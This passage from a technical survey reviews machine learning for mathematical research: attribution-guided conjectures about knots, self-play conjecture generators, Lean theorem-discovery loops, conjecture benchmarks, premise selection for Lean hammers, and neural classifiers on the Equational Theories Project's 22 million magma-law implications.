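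Rabe and colleagues think the results show a strong bias toward true statements, since there are many more ways to write a false statement than a true one. The results are reasonable evidence that the model had learned more than grammar, but they don't show that it could judge truth, because small changes to true formulas often leave them true.

### Finding a formula behind a network's predictions

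In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues used a network to find a pattern and left it to people to state the conjecture. They worked on knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. A knot's invariants are quantities that stay the same however it is bent. One of them, the signature, comes from algebra and is always a whole number. Others, such as the volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot.

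Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It did much better than guessing, which suggested an unknown relation between the two. They then used attribution, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each input. The prediction responded most strongly to three numbers, which describe two loops on a thin tube around the knot. The real number λ describes the loop running along the knot, and the real and imaginary parts of the complex number μ describe the loop running around it. A second network given only these three numbers was almost as accurate.

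The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured that the slope differs from twice the signature by less than c₁ × volume + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂.

This first version was false. Several large collections of knots had supported it, but the mathematicians constructed counterexamples from special braids. They repaired the conjecture by using the injectivity radius, another input that attribution had highlighted. This radius is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. They then proved that the difference is at most c × volume / (injectivity radius)³ for some constant c. The injectivity radius is seldom very small, even for knots of large volume, which helps explain why ordinary knots had not exposed the error. The failure is an example of distribution shift, from ordinary knots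 to specially built ones.

Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that attribution guided mathematicians to this theorem and to progress on a conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which come from algebra. The network's accuracy was evidence only that a relation existed. Mathematicians had to judge whether the relation was new and interesting, and they needed a proof to establish that it was true.

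### Rewarding statements that a prover can barely prove

A generator that trains on human theorems tends to imitate them. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, Minimo, that avoids this by starting from axioms alone. Minimo learns to propose conjectures and to prove them at the same time. It restricts a language model's output so that every conjecture is well formed, and it aims for conjectures that are provable but hard for the current prover. When a search fails to prove its goal, it may still have proved other statements along the way, and Minimo can learn from these as solved problems. In propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, Minimo improved both at proposing true, challenging statements and at proving them.

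Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) starts from existing theorems instead. One language model alternates between writing conjectures related to known theorems and proving statements. It learns to write conjectures by training on earlier ones that it could barely prove, and it learns to prove statements by training on proofs that a proof assistant has accepted. It solved roughly twice as many problems from a large collection as a similar model trained only on attempts at the given problems.

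Such a reward sets the difficulty of the conjectures. For example, suppose the prover makes 16 independent attempts at each conjecture, and the conjecturer earns a reward if one to four attempts succeed.

| Prover's chance of success per attempt | Chance that the conjecture earns the reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | almost 0% |

The conjecturer gets no reward for false statements, because a proof assistant rejects every attempt to prove them. It gets almost no reward for easy statements. If training raises the prover's chance of proving a conjecture from 15% to 50%, the chance of a reward for that conjecture falls from 85% to 4%. The conjecturer therefore has to generate harder statements, and nobody needs to write a scale of difficulty by hand.

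But a statement can be hard without being interesting. If the prover can prove each of ten unrelated facts 80% of the time, none of them would earn a reward on its own. Joined by "and", they form a statement that the prover proves about 11% of the time if the outcomes are independent, and this statement earns the reward about 80% of the time. Long calculations with arbitrary numbers could have the same effect. A conjecturer that trains only on this reward may therefore drift into contrived statements, because writing them is an easier way to reach the right difficulty than finding a new idea. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, warn that a system rewarded only for provable statements may produce routine ones, and that a system rewarded only for ambition may make claims that are unlikely to be true.

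A contrived statement may still be good practice for a prover, but it is a poor addition to a library. These loops test whether a statement is true by trying to prove it, and they use its difficulty for the current prover as a proxy for how interesting it is.

### Learning from earlier proofs without retraining

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's o3 proposes conjectures in Lean, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each one, with Lean's error messages as feedback. The loop adds proved theorems and their proofs to a file, which o3 reads before it proposes or proves anything else. The loop checks novelty with a Lean command that tries to prove the conjecture directly from an existing theorem in mathlib or the file.

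The simpler alternative is to write a statement and its proof together, which favors easy theorems. Suppose a model proposes two theorems equally often and proves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 1%. In 1,000 attempts, writing statement and proof together yields about 250 proofs of the easy theorem and 5 of the hard one. If the model instead retries each statement until it finds a proof or has failed 16 times, the same 1,000 attempts yield fewer proofs of the easy theorem, about 59, but more of the hard one, about 9.

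The experiment supported this. Kasaura and colleagues gave both methods the definitions of three kinds of sets from topology, under neutral names so that o3 could not easily recall facts about them. One kind is the α-open set, which lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The target was the theorem that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open, the hardest step in a result that Olav Njåstad published in 1965. With the same budget, the loop averaged 106 theorems per run and found the target in 5 of 20 runs, while the simpler method averaged 328 theorems and never found it. If both methods were equally likely to find the target, the loop would have an advantage this large by chance 2.4% of the time, and one method or the other would have one 4.7% of the time.

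The file of earlier proofs seems to have been essential. o3 proved the target again in 7 of 80 tries when given the files from the five successful runs, and in none of 80 without them. The proof that Kasaura and colleagues print uses none of the generated theorems as lemmas, so the file probably helped by giving o3 examples of such proofs. The comparison somewhat favors the files, because all five came from successful runs.

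Kasaura and colleagues also asked o3 to prove the target theorem in English, or to answer "False" if it judged the theorem false. It wrongly answered "False" all 16 times, even though it could prove the theorem in Lean after practicing on related ones.

The loop establishes that a conjecture is true by proving it. It checks novelty only against mathlib and its own file, so a theorem from 1965 passed as new. It has no way to measure whether a conjecture is interesting, and the researchers made that judgment themselves by choosing a target they already knew was important.

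### Guessing a withheld answer

*Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConjectureBench, a set of 457 competition and textbook problems with known answers rather than open conjectures. The "conjecture" is the answer, such as a number, a formula or a verdict, which a model has to guess before it can state the problem as a theorem in Lean. For example, "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" becomes a theorem only after someone fills in the complete set of roots, {0, 4}.

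Sivakumar and colleagues asked models to translate each problem into Lean, with or without the answer, and had another model check whether the translation used the right answer. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 78.8% of problems when it was given the answer and on 26.7% when it wasn't. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rates were 80.3% and 30.6%. Even when given the answer, the models failed about a fifth of the time, so the low scores reflect trouble with Lean as well as with guessing the answer. When GPT-4.1 wasn't given the answer, instructions that included worked examples raised its score to 55.8%, but the same instructions without the examples raised it only to 28.9%.

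When asked to output only the answer in Lean, GPT-4.1 got 3.3% right and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 3.7%. The models often wrote definitions or lemmas instead, and the test accepted only answers that Lean could match to the official one by unfolding definitions. On the 114 problems that ask whether a statement is true or false, neither model got any right on the first try. Always giving the same verdict should score higher, so the test was probably measuring the form of the answers rather than the models' judgment.

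ConjectureBench measures whether a guess is correct. Its answers are not new and were not chosen for being interesting. Some models may also have seen them before, since a few outputs used the name of a helper function that appears only in the official solutions.

### Judges of interest

Two studies from November 2026 try to measure whether generated conjectures are worth pursuing. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for one new conjecture based on a given research paper. In one condition, the model had to build a graph of related theorems as it read the literature. Each node records a theorem's setting, hypotheses and conclusion, and each link describes what changes from one theorem to the next and what new idea the change requires. In the other condition, the model had the same budget but could use any method.

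One of the 30 papers is about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles. On each turn, a player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The player to move loses when the piles hold 1 and 2 tokens, 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and so on, in a pattern based on the golden ratio. The paper proves that if somebody relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually follow the old pattern again, shifted by whole numbers.

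In both conditions, the model used simulations to test whether this also holds for a family of similar games, and found that whole-number shifts don't work there. Without the graph, it returned to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. With the graph, it followed citations to a 2009 paper in which a special case of the related games has fractional shifts. It then conjectured a formula for every finite relabeling of every game in the family and checked it on random examples.

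Three language models compared the two conjectures for each of the 30 papers. They chose the one made with the graph in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other in 29, with 11 ties. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But all three models compared the same pairs, and counting each paper only once raises this to 13%. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers chose the conjecture made with the graph for eight of them, without knowing which was which. Random choices would favor the graph at least that often about a fifth of the time.

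The judges rated the conjectures made with the graph as more significant, ambitious and insightful, but less plausible. They preferred the other conjecture on plausibility in 84 judgments and the graph's in 39. Broader claims have more ways to fail, so some trade-off between truth and interest is to be expected. The descriptions on the graph's links may help to avoid false claims. A reviewing model flagged none of nine conjectures as false when the links had descriptions, and four of 18 when the descriptions were missing or the links were random. These numbers are too small to show that the descriptions help, since chance alone would put all four in the second group about 17% of the time.

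Nobody has proved any of these conjectures, so the study measures opinions about their interest, novelty and plausibility. The models searched the literature for earlier versions. This is a broader test of novelty than comparison with one formal library, but it can still miss a known result.

LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, took 61 main theorems from 12 papers, removed each theorem and its proof, and sorted the remaining background into six kinds, such as definitions, the objects under study and the conditions on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then tried to guess each theorem from all six kinds, from five, or from only one, producing 793 conjectures.

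Another language model gave each conjecture two scores from 0 to 1, one for quality (clarity, plausibility and usefulness) and one for agreement with the hidden theorem that the mathematicians had proved. Conjectures generated with the full background averaged 0.931 for quality but only 0.607 for agreement.

| Background given to the model | Agreement with the hidden theorem |
|---|---|
| All six kinds | 0.607 |
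| All except the conditions | 0.520 |
| Only the objects under study | 0.457 |
| Only the conditions | 0.348 |

Leaving out one kind of background usually made little difference, because the others overlapped with it. Leaving out the conditions caused the largest drop, but even that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. LaHue and colleagues suggest that the objects indicate what a conjecture could be about, and the conditions narrow down which claim to make.

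Leaked hints about the theorems may have inflated the agreement scores. One of the six kinds of background was a list of possible generalizations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself had written, and for 12 of the 61 theorems this list nearly revealed the theorem. Memory of the published papers is a less likely explanation, because agreement was similar for the four papers that probably appeared after the model's training data ended (0.630) and the eight older ones (0.619).

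LaHue and colleagues state that neither score establishes truth or novelty. A conjecture that matches the hidden theorem is true but already known. The agreement score is low for any conjecture that doesn't match, whether it is false or a better theorem than the one in the paper. The quality score also depends on the hidden theorem, because the judge could see it. A mathematician who rated 15 separate conjectures by the same criteria agreed only moderately with the judge, whose scores were 0.16 higher on average.

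## Finding premises with language models, 2023 to 2026

As a library of proved statements grows, it gets harder to find the few facts that a new proof needs. In 2016, the DeepMath networks learned to rank facts from formulas alone. Since 2023, researchers have usually started with transformers already trained on large amounts of text or code, then trained them further on records of proofs.

### Comparing vectors, then reading pairs

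Like DeepMath, these systems turn the goal and each library fact into vectors, and can compute the facts' vectors in advance. They rank the facts by their cosine similarity to the goal, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Training usually minimizes a contrastive loss, which compares a fact that the proof used with facts that it didn't use. If s₊ is the goal's similarity to the used fact, and s₁ to sₖ are its similarities to k unused ones, the loss is

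−ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₖ/τ)) ]

The loss is close to 0 when the used fact is much more similar to the goal than any other fact is. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much the unused facts closest to the goal matter. Suppose the goal is again A ∩ B ⊆ A, and its similarity is 0.6 to the subset rule, which the proof uses, 0.5 to the commutativity of ∩, which it doesn't use, and 0.2 to a fact about primes. With τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.13, and training pushes commutativity away from the goal about 400 times as hard as the fact about primes. With τ = 1, it would push only 1.35 times as hard. A low temperature therefore makes the network learn mostly from the unused facts most similar to the goal, including any that would have worked in another proof.

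*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) added a second step for Isabelle. Its network first picks the 1,024 facts closest to the goal from the 30,000 to 50,000 typically available. It then processes the goal together with each of these facts, estimates the probability that the fact is useful, and reorders the list. Processing them together lets the network compare the symbols in the goal directly with those in the fact, but each pair needs a separate run, which would take too long for the whole library.

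The training data contained 4.4 million pairs of a goal and a useful fact. Three quarters of the pairs came from alternative proofs found with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal and a few hundred selected facts to outside provers. These proofs use some facts that the human proofs don't, so fewer useful facts end up as negative examples.

Mikuła and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 theorems by passing its top-ranked facts to Isabelle's own tactics, which had to finish the proof in one step. This method proved 59.5% of the theorems, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer. BM25, a standard formula for matching words, is a fairer comparison because it supplied facts to the same tactics, and it reached 30.6%. A smaller version of the network scored 54.2% without the joint reading and 56.3% with it, so comparing separate vectors provided most of the benefit.

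Earlier training on text and code helped mainly when proof data was scarce. It raised the success rate from 16.8% to 39.2% with about 4,000 pairs, but only from 53.0% to 56.3% with all 4.4 million.

### Premises that no training proof used

In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) built a retriever into ReProver, a prover for Lean. For each goal, ReProver retrieves 100 facts. A second network takes the goal and as many of these facts as fit in its input, then generates the next tactic. For example, to prove that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n, one tactic uses the fact that dividing n by n leaves a remainder of 0. Without retrieval, a model must have memorized that fact's name to use it. Retrieval can put the fact itself in ReProver's input, even if no training proof used it.

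ReProver's retriever minimizes the squared difference between the cosine similarity and a target of 1 for used facts or 0 for unused ones. Some of the unused facts come from the same file as the used one, because an early version often confused facts from the same file. The retriever searches only the facts available at the current point in the library, about 33,000 on average out of 130,000.

Yang and colleagues found that random splits overstate a prover's ability, because libraries contain blocks of nearly identical theorems. One block is about conjugates of quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. If a* is the conjugate of a, two theorems in the block are (a*b)* = b*a and (ab*)* = ba*. Both have the same one-line proof, so a model trained on one theorem can copy its proof for the other. In the harder split, called novel_premises, every test proof uses at least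 one premise that no training proof uses.

| Measure | Random split | Novel premises |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the top 10, BM25 | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| Recall in the top 10, ReProver's retriever | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| Theorems proved, fixed heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| Theorems proved, ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Theorems proved, ReProver with retrieval | 51.2% | 26.3% |

The retriever's recall fell by 10.8 points, more than a quarter, while that of BM25, which learns nothing from proofs, fell by only 1.7 points. This suggests that the retriever had partly learned which facts earlier proofs tended to use.

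The share of theorems that ReProver proved fell by about half on the harder split. Memorization can explain only part of this drop. The share proved by the fixed heuristics, which memorize nothing, fell even more steeply, so the theorems in the harder split must also be harder to prove. Retrieval added 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on the harder one, so it still helped with unfamiliar premises but made up for little of the drop.

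### A hammer for Lean

A hammer, such as Sledgehammer, is a tool that selects premises, translates them and the goal for an outside prover, and converts any proof the prover finds into one that the proof assistant accepts. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first general hammer for Lean, and LeanPremise, the network that selects its premises.

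Zhu and colleagues extracted 469,965 goals from 206,005 proofs, which gave 5.8 million training pairs. For each goal, they counted every fact used in the theorem's whole proof as useful, including those that Lean's automation used without the author naming them, because a hammer has to finish the proof. This gave an average of 12 useful facts per goal. ReProver's labels cover only the facts named in the next tactic. Zhu and colleagues also wrote out names and types in full, so that a fact looks the same whatever notation its author used. They removed 479 basic logical facts, such as "P and true" being equivalent to P, that the network would otherwise keep recommending.

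Zhu and colleagues trained LeanPremise with the contrastive loss, using a temperature of 0.05 and batches of 256 goals. Each goal comes with one useful fact and three unused ones, so a batch has 1,024 facts, and the loss compares every goal with all of them. A fact that is useful for one goal may also be useful for another, in which case the loss leaves it out instead of treating it as a negative. LeanPremise does not process a goal and a fact together as a pair, because doing so brought no gain in early tests.

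LeanHammer searches for a proof with Lean's own rules, tries to apply the top 32 facts directly, and sends subgoals with the top 16 facts to the prover Zipperposition. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 500 randomly chosen mathlib theorems that were kept out of training. They also tested three simpler versions of the hammer, and the last column counts the theorems that at least one of the four versions proved. In the last row, the hammer is given the facts from the human proof.

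| Source of premises | Recall in the top 32 | Proved, full hammer | Proved, any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ReProver's retriever | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise, 82 million parameters | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| LeanPremise or MePo | – | 35.9% | 37.6% |
| Human proof | – | 41.0% | 43.0% |

Perfect premises would raise the last column by 26.1 points over using none. MePo, the symbol-counting filter from the 2000s, achieved 10.6 of these points, and LeanPremise achieved 16.4. With MePo, the hammer also proved some theorems that LeanPremise missed in every version, about 4% of the test set, so the network does not fully replace symbol counting. The full hammer did worse with ReProver's retriever than with no premises, which shows that poor premises can do harm, although that retriever was built to suggest the next tactic.

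Higher recall doesn't necessarily yield many more proofs. When Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller LeanPremise without the extra unused facts, its recall in the top 32 fell from 71.9% to 59.5% on their validation theorems, but the share of theorems proved fell only from 37.6% to 36.8%.

LeanPremise also worked outside mathlib. Zhu and colleagues tested it on six other Lean projects, including one on Fermat's last theorem and one on high-energy physics, without training it on them. The full hammer proved an average of 14.9% of theorems with no premises, 20.7% with LeanPremise and 26.1% with the premises from the human proofs. LeanPremise therefore achieved 52% of the gain that the human proofs' premises gave, almost the same as the 55% on mathlib. The results varied widely between projects. LeanPremise raised the rate from 6% to 24% in the Seymour project but made no difference in two others.

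### Adding the dependency graph

A library also records which definitions and theorems each statement mentions. Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, added these links to ReProver's retriever. A graph network starts from ReProver's vectors and updates the vector of each fact, and of the goal, using the vectors of the facts it mentions. On the random split, recall in the top 10 rose from 39.6% to 50.0%.

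The graph may not have caused this gain. When Petrovčič and colleagues trained single networks with part of the graph removed, recall rose slightly, from 48.5% to 49.3% without the links between facts and to 50.0% without the links between goals and facts. But they removed only one kind of link at a time, so the other kind could have compensated. They had also replaced ReProver's squared error with the contrastive loss and used every other fact in the library as a negative example, and they acknowledge that these changes may explain the improvement.

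### Facts that resemble the goal and facts the proof needs

*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which similarity to the goal is a poor guide to which premises are useful. The goal is to show that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) can't be factored over the integers when p is prime. A short proof in Lean uses three facts: the formula for a geometric sum, the fact that this sum is the pth cyclotomic polynomial, and the fact that cyclotomic polynomials can't be factored. The last fact is the main step, but the goal doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials.

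*TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a search system finds items that match a description with how well it finds premises that are useful in a proof. The system compares vectors of short English summaries of Lean theorems and definitions. Adding names and types, rewriting queries in the style of the summaries, and following links in the dependency graph raised recall in the top 10 from 58.6% to 77.5% when the query described the item. When the task was to find the premises that 69 proofs used, the same changes lowered recall from 22.4% to 16.5%. The exact size of that drop is uncertain with so few theorems, but the large gain in search clearly didn't carry over.

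Kurgan and colleagues also trained the query encoder of a similar system on records of which theorems depend on which facts. On held-out premises, recall in the top 100 rose from 16% to 54%. A network can therefore learn from proofs which facts are useful for a goal, even when those facts don't resemble the goal.

Gao and colleagues instead had a language model sketch a proof first, search for a fact to support each step, and revise the sketch if the library couldn't support it. On the same 69 theorems, this method found 46.1% of the needed premises in the top 10, counting interchangeable facts as one. ReProver's retriever found 5.5% and LeanPremise 4.8%. Gao and colleagues attribute these low scores to the selectors focusing on the current goal rather than the whole proof. That explanation fits ReProver better than LeanPremise, whose labels covered whole proofs. The sketch adds a plan for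 the proof, which is hard to recover by comparing two vectors.

### DAPS and competition problems

A network trained on records of proofs also learns which facts are used most often. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 10% of the items in mathlib receive 56% of all dependency links, so a selector can score well by favoring common facts whatever the goal. Their selector, DAPS, is designed to find rarer facts by combining each fact's text with information about its neighbors in the dependency graph. Its contrastive loss also averages over several facts from the same proof instead of using one at a time.

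On theorems from files kept out of training, DAPS found 78.7% of the useful facts in its top 16, compared with 67.3% for LeanPremise retrained on the same data. Its advantage was largest for the rarest facts, where it found 50.1% in its top 32, compared with 39.4% for LeanPremise.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the group loss with one that uses a single fact, recall in the top 32 fell by 33.3 points to 56.0%. The group loss probably helps less than this drop suggests, because LeanPremise also trains on one useful fact at a time and scored higher than 56.0% with a list half as long.

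Chen and colleagues then gave lists of premises to two provers that write a whole proof at once. The table shows the percentage of miniF2F competition problems the provers solved within one, two or four attempts. LeanExplore is a search engine for Lean libraries.

| Premises from | Goedel-Prover-V2, 1 | 2 | 4 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 43.62 | 49.90 | 34.07 | 42.23 | 48.23 |
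| MePo | 37.92 | 44.74 | 50.60 | 35.60 | 43.06 | 47.75 |
| LeanPremise | 37.45 | 43.90 | 48.93 | 34.89 | 43.57 | 49.19 |
| LeanExplore | 40.37 | 47.18 | 52.36 | 36.73 | 44.29 | 48.72 |
| DAPS | 39.96 | 47.51 | 54.03 | 38.11 | 44.70 | 49.06 |

With one attempt, DAPS added 3.48 points for Goedel-Prover and 4.04 for DeepSeek-Prover. With four attempts, the gain grew to 4.13 points for Goedel-Prover but shrank to 0.83 for DeepSeek-Prover. More attempts can therefore replace good premises for DeepSeek-Prover but not for Goedel-Prover.

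With four attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover solved fewer problems with premises from LeanPremise than with none, and so did DeepSeek-Prover with premises from MePo and two other selectors. Each loss was only one or two of the test's 244 problems and may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues point out that neither prover had been trained with lists of premises, so provers that had might gain more.

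### Retrieval for stronger provers

Retrieval can greatly help a language model that has no other way to search the library. Gao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write proofs for FATE-H, a set of 100 hard algebra problems, and revise them up to eight times using Lean's error messages. The model solved 4 problems without retrieval and 20 with their system. *LeanCat* (2025) reports a similar result for category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures. An agent based on Gemini 3 Pro solved 7.5% of the medium problems without library search and 17.5% with it. It solved hard problems only with search.

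A stronger agent gained less from search tools. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on FATE-H using the model Sonnet 5. The agent solved 34.0% of the problems without a special search tool, 30.7% with the older Lean Finder, and 39.3% with the paper's new tool. Each search uses part of a fixed budget, so a tool that returns poor results can leave the agent solving fewer problems. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes agents that write programs and prove them correct, also found that library search raised the cost without helping the agents solve more problems.

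The agent that scored 34.0% was selecting premises itself, since it could remember much of mathlib and search the library's files for text. Sonnet 5 is weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may need a separate selector even less. Gao and colleagues note that a capable agent can re-prove a lemma instead of finding it, but this takes extra computation and duplicates part of the library.

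## Predicting 22 million algebraic implications, 2024 to 2025

The Equational Theories Project determined whether each of the 4,694 magma laws with at most four operations implies each of the others. This produced 22 million questions with exact answers, which a truth classifier needs for training. Terence Tao launched the project in September 2024 to try out new ways for many people to do mathematics together with computers. By 14 April 2025, its members had proved or refuted every implication in Lean.

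Bolan and colleagues found that automated provers could quickly supply the proofs needed for the true implications. Small multiplication tables and linear formulas refuted many of the false ones. One such formula is x ◇ y = 2x + 2y, where results are replaced by their remainders after division by 5. This operation is commutative, but (x ◇ y) ◇ z is 4x + 4y + 2z and x ◇ (y ◇ z) is 2x + 4y + 4z, so commutativity doesn't imply associativity. About two dozen false implications needed delicate, custom counterexamples. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

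Language models helped little with the difficult cases. In October 2024, when many pairs were still open, Tao (2024) asked the members for other ideas in *How could machine learning/AI be deployed on this project?* Jose Brox proposed training classifiers on the settled pairs, then using explanation methods to find the patterns behind their predictions and turn those patterns into theorems.

Brox expected a network to detect, for example, the leftmost variable on each side of a law. In the magma where x ◇ y = x, every expression equals its leftmost variable, so a law holds there exactly when both of its sides start with the same variable. The associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z therefore holds in this magma but the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x doesn't, so associativity can't imply commutativity. A network could learn to reject such pairs from these four leftmost variables alone, and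 the rejections would always be correct.

### A network that reads characters

Brox and Fernando Vaquerizo had a working network within days. On 18 October, Brox (2024) reported an accuracy of 99.44% in *Machine learning, first results*, a thread on the project's forum. This was so high that the two wondered whether their data file was wrong.

The final version is a five-layer convolutional network that reads the two laws as a string of characters and outputs "yes" or "no". Unlike the convolutional model in *DeepMath*, it retains the position of each character pattern, so it can distinguish patterns in one law from patterns in the other.

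Bolan and colleagues trained the network on a random 60% of the pairs, used 20% to decide when to stop, and tested it on the other 20%. It classified 99.7% of the test pairs correctly. At that rate, it would make about 66,000 errors over the whole table. Their paper later mentions "0.03% of noise", which should read 0.3%. They then repeated the training with much less data.

| Share of pairs used for training | Training pairs | Training pairs per law, as the first law | Test accuracy |
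|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13,220,000 | 2,816 | 99.7% |
| 5% | 1,102,000 | 235 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 220,000 | 47 | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 110,000 | 23 | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 4.7 | 92.2% |

As a control, they gave every pair a random label and retrained the network, which then scored 49.99%. This rules out some simple mistakes, such as a label leaking into the input or the same pairs appearing in both training and testing. But random labels also destroy every regularity in the real answers, so the control can't show which regularities the network used.

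The data came from 16 October 2024, when 362 of the hardest implications were still unsettled. The scores therefore say nothing about those.

### How far one bit per law goes

The 1,496 trivial laws, which force a magma to have a single element, account for 1,496 × 4,694 = 7,022,224 of the 8,178,279 true implications. The other 1,156,055 are among the 15 million pairs that start with a nontrivial law, of which only 7.7% are true. A rule that labels a pair true if its first law is trivial and false otherwise therefore makes 1,156,055 errors in 22,033,636 pairs, so it is 94.8% accurate.

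Adding one more class of laws raises this to 97.7%. Berlioz and Melliès (2026), in *The latent space of equational theories*, count 419 laws equivalent to x ◇ y = z ◇ w, which makes all products equal. Each of these laws implies every law with ◇ on both sides, because both sides then equal the same constant. It also implies x = x, but no other law on the list. By their counts, 1,555 laws have ◇ on both sides, so the 419 laws account for 419 × 1,556 = 651,964 of the remaining true implications.

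| Rule for answering "true" | What the rule needs to know | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | 62.9% |
| One side of the first law is a single variable that is missing from the other side | The text of the first law | 80.3% |
| The first law is trivial | One bit per law | 94.8% |
| The first law is trivial, or it makes all products equal and the second law has ◇ on both sides or is x = x | Slightly more than one bit per law | 97.7% |

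The second rule works because x does not appear on the right side of a law such as x = y ◇ (z ◇ y). Once y and z are chosen, the right side has a fixed value while x can still be any element, so all elements must be equal. Counting the possible expressions shows that 816 of the 1,496 trivial laws have this form. The other 680 have the single variable on both sides, and some of them are hard to recognize as trivial. One is x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), and every known proof that it is trivial began with a computer search.

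With a random split, a network can memorize which laws are trivial instead of learning to recognize them. Even the smallest training set, 0.1% of the pairs, contains an average of 4.7 pairs that start with any given law. For a trivial law all of these are true, and for a nontrivial one nearly all are usually false. A lookup table could therefore label a law trivial if every training pair that starts with it is true. A rough calculation puts this table's score at about 94% when it is built from the smallest training set. The network trained on the same amount of data scored 92.2%, so its score is no evidence that it learned any algebra.

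The networks trained on 0.5% or more did better than all four rules, so they must have learned something else. They could still have done this by memorizing finer facts about each law. The complete table of answers and the text of the laws compress together to 40 kB, or about 68 bits per law. The network's compressed file is 700 kB, so the network had ample room to store what it needed.

### Transitivity, variable counts and a missing control

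The project's members argued about what the network had learned. In Brox's thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich suspected it had learned to use transitivity. Suppose the training data includes the facts that law B implies law C and that law A does not imply C. Then A can't imply B, since A would otherwise imply C. A network could therefore answer the test question "does A imply B?" without using the text of any of the three laws.

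Bolan and colleagues reply that the whole table follows by transitivity from about 600,000 explicit answers, or 2.7% of the pairs. Their network did well when trained on 1% and even 0.5% of the pairs, chosen at random rather than for how much follows from them. They conclude that transitivity alone probably can't explain the network's accuracy.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Getting every pair right takes 600,000 answers, but a score of 99% allows 220,000 errors. The rule that scores 94.8% needs only 4,694 bits, most of which can be learned from a small random sample. Strict transitivity may well be insufficient, but a network can also use the fact that laws fall into groups with nearly the same implications. The 4,694 laws form only 1,415 classes of equivalent laws.

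Tao suggested more crudely that the network might be reacting to the number of variables in each law. A law with few variables seldom implies one with more. For example, commutativity has two variables and doesn't imply associativity, which has three. There are exceptions, such as x = x ◇ x, which implies x ◇ y = (x ◇ x) ◇ y, but a network can still score well with a rule that is usually right. Brox replied that methods for explaining the network's predictions should settle the question, and thought the network probably used several kinds of patterns. Bolan and colleagues report no results from such methods.

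Tao also proposed an experiment to separate the two sources of information. It would keep the table of answers but shuffle the laws, so that each row and column gets the text of some other law. The table would still have its transitivity and its groups of similar laws, but the text would no longer have any connection with the answers. Any drop in the network's accuracy would measure how much the meaning of the laws contributes, and no drop would mean that the network was not using it. Accuracy on the shuffled table could easily exceed 90%, because the text would still identify each law and the network could memorize which ones imply everything. According to the project's final report, from December 2025, nobody had yet run this experiment.

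In *Graph ML*, Pietro Monticone (2024) describes how he and Claudio Moroni treated the laws as points and the true implications as arrows between them, hid some of the arrows, and trained six networks to predict which were missing. Each network computes a vector for every law from the arrows around it, then estimates the probability of an arrow from one law to another. The networks received only an identifying code for each law, not its equation.

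The best network reached an AUROC of 0.99976 on hidden implications mixed with an equal number of false ones, and did slightly better at telling one-way implications from their reverses. The weakest network, which could not represent the direction of an implication, scored 0.85 on the mixed test and exactly 0.5 on the reverses. For comparison, knowing only which laws are trivial would give an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of Monticone's three tests.

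Structure alone is therefore enough for nearly perfect predictions when most of the implications are given. Monticone and Moroni trained on 85% of the one-way implications, so we can't tell from their result how accurate predictions from structure would be with 1% of the pairs. They also report rankings instead of accuracy. Still, the convolutional network's 99.7% accuracy with 60% of the pairs doesn't prove that it understood the equations, since networks that weren't given the equations did comparably well.

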